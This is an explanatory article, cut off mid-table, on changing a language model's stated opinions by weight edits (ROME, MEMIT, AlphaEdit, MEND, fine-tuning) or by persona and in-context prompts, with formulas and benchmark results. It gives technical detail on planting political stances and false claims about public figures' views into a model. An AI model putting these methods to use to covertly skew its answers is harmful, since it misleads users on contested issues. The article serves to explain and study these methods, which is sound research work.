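# Changing a Language Model's Opinions on Specific Topics: Weight Editing Compared with Persona Prompts

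## What does it mean to control a language model's opinion?

Controlling a language model's opinion means changing the position it expresses on one topic, such as a tax or an immigration rule. People do this either by altering a small part of the model or by adding text to its input that describes someone whose views it should express.

A language model is a program that takes in text and repeatedly calculates which word or word fragment is likely to come next. It does this using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Most opinion-editing experiments use open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. The prompt is the text a user or a company gives the model. The context is everything the model takes in before it answers: the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's standing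 instructions, and sometimes material from older chats.

Context alone can slightly shift a language model's political answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same election questions just before the November midterms, twice with memory of past chats on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

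*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation of why a model gives an opinion when asked. In its first stage of training, on a vast body of text, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters. Further training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, a user's request fills one turn of a dialogue, and the language model completes the next by simulating how the Assistant would respond. It answers a question about taxes if the Assistant is the sort of character who would answer it. The theory has evidence behind it, but it leaves open whether anything in the model deserves to be called belief. The term "stated opinion" avoids that question because it covers only the stance a model expresses as its own when someone asks.

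### Three targets that share one word

Researchers use "opinion" for at least three things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The most obvious target is the opinion the model itself states when asked a question such as "Do you think governments should tax sugary drinks?" There is no record to check the answer against, so nobody can mark it right or wrong.

An attributed stance is the position a model says some other person holds. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied only attributed stances, using questions such as "What is Donald Trump's opinion on 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'?" They collected 2,178 documented positions of 261 public figures from a website that compiles speeches and voting records, then tried to make models assert the opposite. These questions have correct answers,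 so a successful edit makes the model say something false about a real person. The edit may not change the model's stated opinion. A model that now reports that Trump supports higher taxes could still give its old answer when asked whether the taxes are a good idea.

In other work, success means matching the stance of one particular user, whatever it is. For example, a model might be given a person's forty answers to a survey and asked to predict their answer to a question about a sugar tax. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) similarly had models infer a participant's new answers from earlier ones. In a check on 100 participants, four differently worded instructions to be consistent gave much the same results. An instruction to be inconsistent pushed agreement with the real people below chance, which at least shows that the instruction had an effect. *Towards Effective Model Editing for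 LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) pursued the same goal with weight edits meant to make a model recall and apply a given user's preferences.

Persona prompts make it somewhat harder to distinguish a model's own opinion from a character's. A model told to answer as a retired nurse from Ohio will write "I think" even though the user has asked for the nurse's opinion.

### Two ways to change an answer, and four tests

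A weight edit is a small change to a model's weights, meant to alter its answers on one topic only. In the most common type, an algorithm computes an adjustment to a single layer of the network. The edit affects everyone who uses that copy of the model until someone reverses it. A persona prompt gets the model to answer as a character it can already simulate, without changing the weights, and works only while the prompt is in the context.

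Suppose a model gives a balanced answer on sugar taxes, and somebody edits the model to favour them. Four tests measure how well the edit worked.

| Test | Example question after the edit | What a good edit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Should the government tax sugary drinks?" (the question used for the edit) | A clear yes |
| Generalisation | "Our council wants to cut childhood diabetes. Is a levy on soda worth trying?" | Advice in favour, with reasons that fit |
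| Locality | "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" | The same answer as before the edit |
| Persistence | "Sugar taxes hit the poor hardest. Surely you don't support one?" | Continued support for the tax |

Cao and colleagues built their benchmark around these four headings. To test generalisation, they rephrased the original question, turned it into yes-or-no questions worded in each direction, and made it multiple choice, once telling the model to analyse the evidence before choosing. To test persistence, they told the model that the opposite stance is "well-documented" and asked why it was suggesting otherwise. To test locality, they asked about the same politician on other issues and other politicians on the same issue.

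Generalisation and locality are harder to separate for stated opinions. If the sugar-tax edit also makes the model more favourable towards an alcohol tax, the change could count as generalisation, since anyone who supports the first tax on health grounds has some reason to support the second. Someone who wanted to change only the sugar answer would call it spillover, meaning an unwanted change outside the edit's target. Experimenters choose between these readings when they decide which questions test generalisation and which test locality, so their scores depend on that choice.

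The same tests apply to a persona prompt. Telling a model to answer as a retired nurse may well produce answers in favour of a sugar tax, but it will probably also affect the model's answers about hospital funding.

### Multiple choice, free text, and why they disagree

The easiest way to measure a stated opinion is to offer fixed options, often from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and record which one the model picks. Some researchers read the model's written answer, while others look up the probability the model assigns to each option as its next word. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which the most probable option often did not match the written answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that researchers can learn little about longer texts from methods based on a single generated word.

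The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a second model judge the text. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and scored each answer from 0 to 2. An answer got 0 if it did not state the target opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion with no evidence or with evidence that did not hold up, and 2 if it gave consistent evidence.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the best-known case against relying on questionnaires. They gave ten models of that period the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions with four answer options and no neutral one. When free to respond as they liked, all ten models often failed to pick an option, and several GPT versions never picked one. In a sample of these non-answers, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. Many models did choose when the prompt demanded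 it, but small changes in wording could change their answers. Replacing the opening question with a near-synonym, such as one asking for the model's "thoughts" instead of its "view", produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral 7B.

The team then asked those two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and other free text on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did so on 23. The missing neutral option cannot explain these flips, because the free-text prompts also required a clear stance. Every flip went from agreement to disagreement, which may matter more, because a habit of agreeing with any questionnaire statement would produce that pattern.

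Those models are now outdated. Newer ones seem more consistent, but their opinions still vary with the format and wording of a question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For the seven open-weight models, multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Changing only the loaded terms in a question ("undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants") reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%.

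Part of the disagreement between formats comes from the judges. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three judges to score the models' texts. On texts from open-weight models, the correlation between any two judges was between 0.70 and 0.79, and their combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.85. On texts from closed models, the correlations between judges fell to between 0.44 and 0.62, and the study did not compare those scores with human ratings. Free-text scores are therefore least reliable for closed models, which include some of the products people use.

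Another part may come from the models' reaction to being tested. Chalkidis (2026) argues in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that a question with listed options resembles a benchmark, and that a model may answer it differently from a user's request. Prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence have a similar weakness. When model annotators judged which of three prompts a real person would most plausibly have typed, they put the fixed-sentence prompt first in 15.5% of cases and a prompt written by another model first in 45.0%. The difference was smaller for human annotators, at 24.7% and 36.1%. Chalkidis shows that models can often recognise a test, but not that recognising it changes their answers.

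Whether an edit appears to succeed can depend on the format of the test questions. Cao and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ROME, a widely used method that finds the layer holding an association and rewrites the association there. The edited model chose the target stance in 94.5% of plain multiple-choice questions. The figure fell to 33.0% when the model had to analyze the evidence first and the scoring required that analysis to support the target.

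### Where six models stand before anyone intervenes

Language models differ in the opinions they express even before anyone tries to change them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026) compared six models on 107 policy proposals ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. Most of the proposals came from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. The study combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and with a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, which made 24,717 Swedish-language prompts per model and 148,302 attempted responses in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-step scale from purely for the proposal to purely against it, with refusals in a separate category.

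The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals on which at least half of the texts it wrote from neutral prompts fell into one category. The last column gives the average correlation between a model's positions and those of the other five.

| Model | Purely supportive | Neutral or ambivalent | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0.81 |
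| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0.63 |

GPT differs from the other models mainly in its caution, and Grok in its positions. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The study measured outputs, so it cannot show the cause. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant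 after correction for the number of comparisons, so the study did not find that the models favoured a party.

The counts of supportive texts may be unreliable. No model produced a majority of opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, although these range from raising taxes on the rich to leaving the EU. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already leans towards yes. Chalkidis found the same distortion in two other models, where inserting text into a neutrally framed prompt overstated the model's leaning in the direction of that text. The planned human check of the judge was also unfinished when the paper appeared. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts, and Grok rejected a third legal gender even though the wording favoured support.

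A different test can still give different results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, and even Grok leaned left more often than not. The newspaper and the Swedish team used different questions and some different model versions, so their results do not strictly conflict. Showing that a model's opinion has shifted therefore requires a baseline from the same model, measured with the same questions and scoring.

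In the Swedish study, the positive and negative framings also largely determined which side the models argued. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, the models wrote in favour of it in 83% to 93% of cases on average, and when it called the proposal a bad idea, they wrote against it in 97% to 99%. Although an essay written to order is not a stated opinion, even Grok, the outlier under neutral framing, followed these instructions about as reliably as the other models.

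## How does a weight edit rewrite what a model has stored?

A weight edit relies on a theory of how a model stores what it has learned. Researchers developed that theory, and most of the editing methods based on it, for facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. People who edit opinions first rewrite each opinion as a subject paired with an answer, then use the same methods, as Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) did with survey responses in *PERSONAEDIT*.

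### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Much of the early work used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. Both are now far behind current models.

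In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a list of numbers that it calculates from that state. The MLP has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the hidden state into a longer list, k. The second matrix, W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk.

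*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In this view, k is a key, v is its value, and one matrix holds many such pairs. Retrieval is approximate because the pairs share the same weights and similar keys interfere with each other. When the model reaches the end of the name "Space Needle", the MLPs in its middle layers add what it has learned about the tower. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant item, such as "Seattle", to the point where the model predicts the next word.

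### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a procedure they called causal tracing to find the layers responsible for a model's answer. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they ran the model normally and saved every hidden state. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so that the model mostly lost the answer. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that state contributes to the answer.

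For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The team then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, ten layers at a time. At the same token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. This pattern has exceptions. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" was the important token and "Electric" had little effect.

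### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues used these results to build ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single MLP matrix in a middle layer. For example, an editor might want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME first finds the key by generating 50 short random snippets of text, putting "Space Needle" after each, and averaging the lists k that reach W at the last token of the name. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect the key. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same key, and the information about which fact to change has to go into the value.

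Before changing any weights, ROME finds the value v by gradient descent, a search that improves a list of numbers in small steps. The goal is a v that would make the model continue "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris" if the MLP produced v at the last token of the name. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

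The last step rewrites the matrix so that k returns v:

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

W₀ is the matrix before the edit, and W is the matrix after it. v − W₀k is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. kᵀ is k written as a row instead of a column. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in the store, so it measures how strongly those keys point in each direction, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Because no list of those keys exists, ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that W maps k exactly to v. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

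The formula finds the matrix W that best fits the old pairs, in the least-squares sense, among all matrices that return v for k. K is the matrix whose columns are the old keys, V is the matrix of their values, and C = KKᵀ. If training left W₀ as the best fit to the old pairs, then W₀C = VKᵀ. The constraint Wk = v adds a term with a column of unknown numbers, Λ, so the condition becomes WC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W − W₀)C = Λkᵀ, and so W = W₀ + ΛkᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying by k and setting Wk equal to v gives Λ = (v − W₀k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which completes the formula.

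### A toy edit and the shift rule

Keys with two entries are enough to show what the update does, though real keys have thousands. Let W₀ and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W₀ maps every key to itself. The editor wants to map the key k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). The gap v − W₀k is (−1, 1), the row kᵀC⁻¹ is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The update therefore has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

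| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), a partly opposed key | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.2) | −0.6 |

The last column comes from a general rule. Multiplying the update formula by any other key k' gives

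Wk' − W₀k' = (v − W₀k) · kᵀC⁻¹k' / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first part on the right is the gap from the original edit, and the fraction is a single number, the shift factor. The layer's output for every key therefore moves along the same line as its output for the edited key, by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. The output for the similar key in the table moves by 0.8 of the gap, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

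The rule moves another topic if its key overlaps with the edited one and leaves it in place otherwise, whether or not the two topics are related in meaning. The choice of subject token therefore matters. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the same formula but takes the key at the word "I".

C affects which keys count as overlapping. Suppose the store contains two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). C then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and for the same edit the row kᵀC⁻¹ becomes (1, −1). The factor for (1, 1) is now 0, so that key keeps its old output, whereas with the identity matrix its factor would have been 1. The key (0, 1), which is not in the store, has a factor of −1, so its output changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). ROME's protection works best for keys like those in its Wikipedia sample, and it can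 make the edit's effect on other keys worse.

A single ROME edit works fairly well. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 of the 21,919 false statements in their CounterFact collection, starting each edit from the original GPT-2 XL. In essentially every case, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. To test locality, they used similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. The model preferred the old answer in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements also made the model prefer the new answer in every case, but it then preferred the old answer in only 40.4% of the locality cases.

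These scores compare the probabilities of only two answers, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the model's output. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers rated text from ROME-edited models as somewhat less fluent, but more consistent with the new fact, than text from models edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, because that question has a different subject and so a different key.

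### From one edit to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeated use damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to make thousands of edits together. It collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as the columns of R. The update to a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

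where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number that the editor chooses. A larger number gives more weight to old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME: ROME imposes the new pair as an exact condition, while MEMIT fits new and old pairs together with the least total error. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT's update is half the size of ROME's, and the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), midway between its old and new values.

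MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes the layer 8 hidden state that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then contributes a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

MEMIT does much better than ROME when thousands of facts are edited. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of factual questions, into GPT-J. After MEMIT, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rephrased ones as intended. After ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, it answered 21.0% of the edited questions as intended, down from 26.4% before any editing. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9% with ROME, but only to 26.6% with MEMIT.

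MEMIT is less reliable when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to GPT-J one fact at a time. GPT-J lost far fewer earlier edits with MEMIT than with ROME, but its answers about neighbouring subjects still worsened steadily.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by limiting the directions in which an update can act. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the knowledge to preserve and look for directions that those keys do not use. A matrix P removes everything else from the update. If K₀ holds the preserved keys, then PK₀ = 0, and so an update of the form ΔP changes none of their outputs. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the keys of earlier edits. The full update is

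ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of the earlier edits and I is the identity matrix.

In the toy case, the editor can preserve (0, 1) and still edit (1, 0). If the editor also preserves (0.8, 0.6), the two preserved keys together use every direction in the plane, so no edit is possible. Real keys leave more room, but almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue (a measure of how much the preserved keys use it) is at most 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents.

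The table shows CounterFact results for Llama3-8B after 2,000 sequential edits, along with results from a later reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026). All scores are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
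| AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit after 5,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Efficacy here is how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model that had lost all knowledge of the subject would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT score not far above 50%, and AlphaEdit falls to that level by 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit's locality score also drops by more than 20 points after 2,000 edits, despite the guarantee. On GPT-J, MEMIT did almost as well as AlphaEdit in efficacy and generalisation, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model.

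GPT-J's efficacy fell to 48.3% at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may run out at around 5,000 edits, but the recovery, which they could not account for, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), where efficacy after 2,000 edits was 48.9% and 45.3%. Both models differ in design from those for which Fang and colleagues wrote their code. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which breaks the assumption that the effect of a change in W reaches the hidden state unscaled.

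Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even where their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. They could not determine whether the edits or a remaining bug caused this. The uncertainty is serious for opinion editing because users mostly encounter a model's opinions in free text.

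Later work has concentrated on long sequences of edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) lists eleven successors to ROME and MEMIT that locate, calculate or restrain the update differently. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to them. This rotates the weights without changing their overall size. The method chooses the layer for each fact by finding the one that responds most strongly to the input, then edits that layer and the two adjacent ones.

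Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give the clearest account of why sequences of edits fail. They combine the main methods into a single objective, with one weight on fitting the new pairs and another on keeping the old ones. The solution becomes ROME's as the first weight grows without limit, and AlphaEdit's as the second does. They also calculate an upper limit on how far the edited matrix can drift from the original. This limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that disregard earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that penalise changes to earlier edits. After each new edit, their own update rule gives the same matrix, apart from rounding errors, as fitting all the edits so far in one batch, and its drift limit does not grow with the number of edits.

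In their tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. Batch and sequential editing have the same solution for a single edit, so the advance helps someone who installs hundreds of opinions over time but not someone who installs only one.

### Learned updates and fine-tuning

ROME and its successors calculate their updates from a formula. MEND, an earlier method introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), uses a second, trained network to propose the update. It starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use, which measures how much the error on the new example depends on each weight. For one layer and one token, this gradient is a rank-one matrix δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. MEND's network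 takes in u and δ and returns altered versions of both, and the edit subtracts a multiple of the altered vectors' product from the weights. Using u and δ instead of the full gradient keeps the task manageable, because a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, while u and δ together have 20,000.

To train this network, Mitchell and colleagues make a trial edit and measure two errors: how improbable the new answer is for a rephrased question, and how much the model's predictions change on an unrelated question. Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two. Much as in the shift rule, the effect of each rank-one piece on another input depends on the overlap between that input and the altered u. ROME obtains the corresponding direction from C, while MEND learns it from examples.

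MEND's results therefore depend on those examples. In Meng and colleagues' single-edit tests on GPT-2 XL, MEND scored 99.1% on efficacy but only 37.9% on locality. Training it on CounterFact itself raised generalisation from 65.4% to 97.0% but lowered locality to 5.5%.

Fine-tuning changes the weights through training, without a formula for the update or a second network. In its narrowest form, it trains one layer on the new answer. FT-L, an early version, trains only on the answer's last token, while FT-M trains on the whole answer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. The resulting change can have a rank of, say, 8 or 32, while a ROME edit has a rank of one.

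Editing researchers long regarded fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this reputation largely to the way earlier studies ran it. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next without returning. Yang and colleagues went through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training. On 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised FT-M's efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5%, while FT-L's stayed at zero. Under the old procedure, later facts overwrote earlier ones, and by the end FT-M's success rate was 96% on the last fifth of the facts but 51% on the first.

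The paper's final method, LocFT-BF, also trains on several facts at each step and chooses the layer by experiment. It handled 100,000 edits and worked on models of up to 72 billion weights, much larger than those in most editing studies. With only one example to learn, however, the old and new orders of training are the same, so ROME's advantage over fine-tuning in the single-edit tests on GPT-2 XL still holds. But someone fine-tuning an opinion can write many rephrasings of it and train on them all.

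### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at a range of layers, then edited the fact with ROME at each one. If the assumption held, edits would work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

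Tracing effect had almost no relation to edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

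ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably lay between the last layer and the rest. That may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same result with rephrased prompts, neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL and constrained fine-tuning. They also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model recall it from a noisy prompt like those used in tracing. Across these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

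This seems to contradict Meng and colleagues, who had reported that ROME generalised best at about layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to where the MLP effects peaked in tracing. But they averaged over many facts to find that the best layers for editing roughly matched the layers with the largest effects. Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts and found that tracing a fact did not show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could hold a fact even if only some do. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

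Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Later work mostly supports them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 160 different locations in Llama3-8B, one at a time, and nearly all of them could store the new facts. Edits to early layers generalised best to rephrased questions, while edits to later layers did less harm to the model's general abilities. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing may not even give a stable location, since it placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt.

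Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In the other, Dream, it was 0.33, because edits still worked in layers where tracing scores had dropped. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. Edits to the traced layers had an efficacy of 95.2%, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers. The gap was wider on a finer-grained test of generalisation, at 75.0% against 70.9%.

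Some developers now choose layers in other ways. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients for both the old and the new answer. Others still use the block of layers with the largest tracing effects, as *Moir* (2026) does. This can be a reasonable starting point because the averages sometimes agree, but only trial edits show whether another layer would work better. Trials matter even more for opinions, because Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts in English, and Meng and colleagues did not study other kinds of learned belief.

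## How does a persona description change what a model says?

A persona description placed before a question changes which answers are likely without changing the model's weights. Attention carries information from the description into the hidden states of later tokens. In the layer equation v = Wk, this changes the key k, so the same matrix W returns a different value v, whereas a weight edit changes W itself.

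A short description can change many answers because training text links personal details with views. A simplified formula treats the answer as an average over the kinds of character who might be speaking, each counted according to how well they fit the description:

P(answer | persona) = Σ P(answer | character) · P(character | persona)

Suppose a model can answer as only two kinds of character. One cares most about public health and supports a sugar tax with probability 0.8, while the other dislikes new taxes and supports it with probability 0.2. If both are equally likely, the probability of support is 0.5. If the words "retired nurse" raise the probability of the health-minded character to 0.75, the probability of support rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A persona prompt is hard to confine to one topic because the character probabilities affect every answer, including the one on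 hospital funding. Real models are more complicated, but the formula fits the persona selection model.

### One survey question, three prompts

Persona prompts differ in how much they leave the model to infer. The table shows three that could come before the survey question "Do you favour or oppose a tax on sugary drinks?"

| Type of prompt | Example | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | "You are a 67-year-old retired nurse from Ohio with an income of $45,000." | The opinion itself |
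| Explicit opinion | "You are a retired nurse who favours a tax on sugary drinks." | Only the reasons and the tone |
| Past answers | "You strongly favour warning labels on junk food. You somewhat favour higher cigarette taxes." | How views on related issues carry over |

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of giving a model demographic facts: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short autobiographical text, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of a given demographic group.

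A person may have answered hundreds of questions, so Huang and colleagues, in *PERSONAEDIT*, retrieved only the three most relevant past answers, either by shared words or by similarity of meaning. Other researchers put the whole survey record into the prompt to build a "digital twin", a simulation of one person. The prompt in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes instructions to stay consistent with the person's earlier answers and to allow for human uncertainty and biases.

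Someone who wants a model to give a particular answer would most obviously state that opinion in the persona description. Demographic facts and past answers are useful to researchers who want to predict what a real person or group would say, and most published tests measure such predictions.

### In-context editing

In-context editing is the closest prompt-based counterpart of a weight edit. The prompt contains the new fact or opinion and worked examples that show where the change applies and where it does not. The best-known version is IKE (in-context knowledge editing), from 2023. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) describes the IKE prompt as the new fact plus 32 demonstrations.

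The demonstrations come in three types, which *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects with the competing goals of efficacy, generalisation and locality. An IKE prompt for the sugar-tax opinion might include these:

| Type | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The new answer to the original question | Should the government tax sugary drinks? Yes. |
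| Update | The same answer to a rephrased question | Is a levy on soda a good idea? Yes. |
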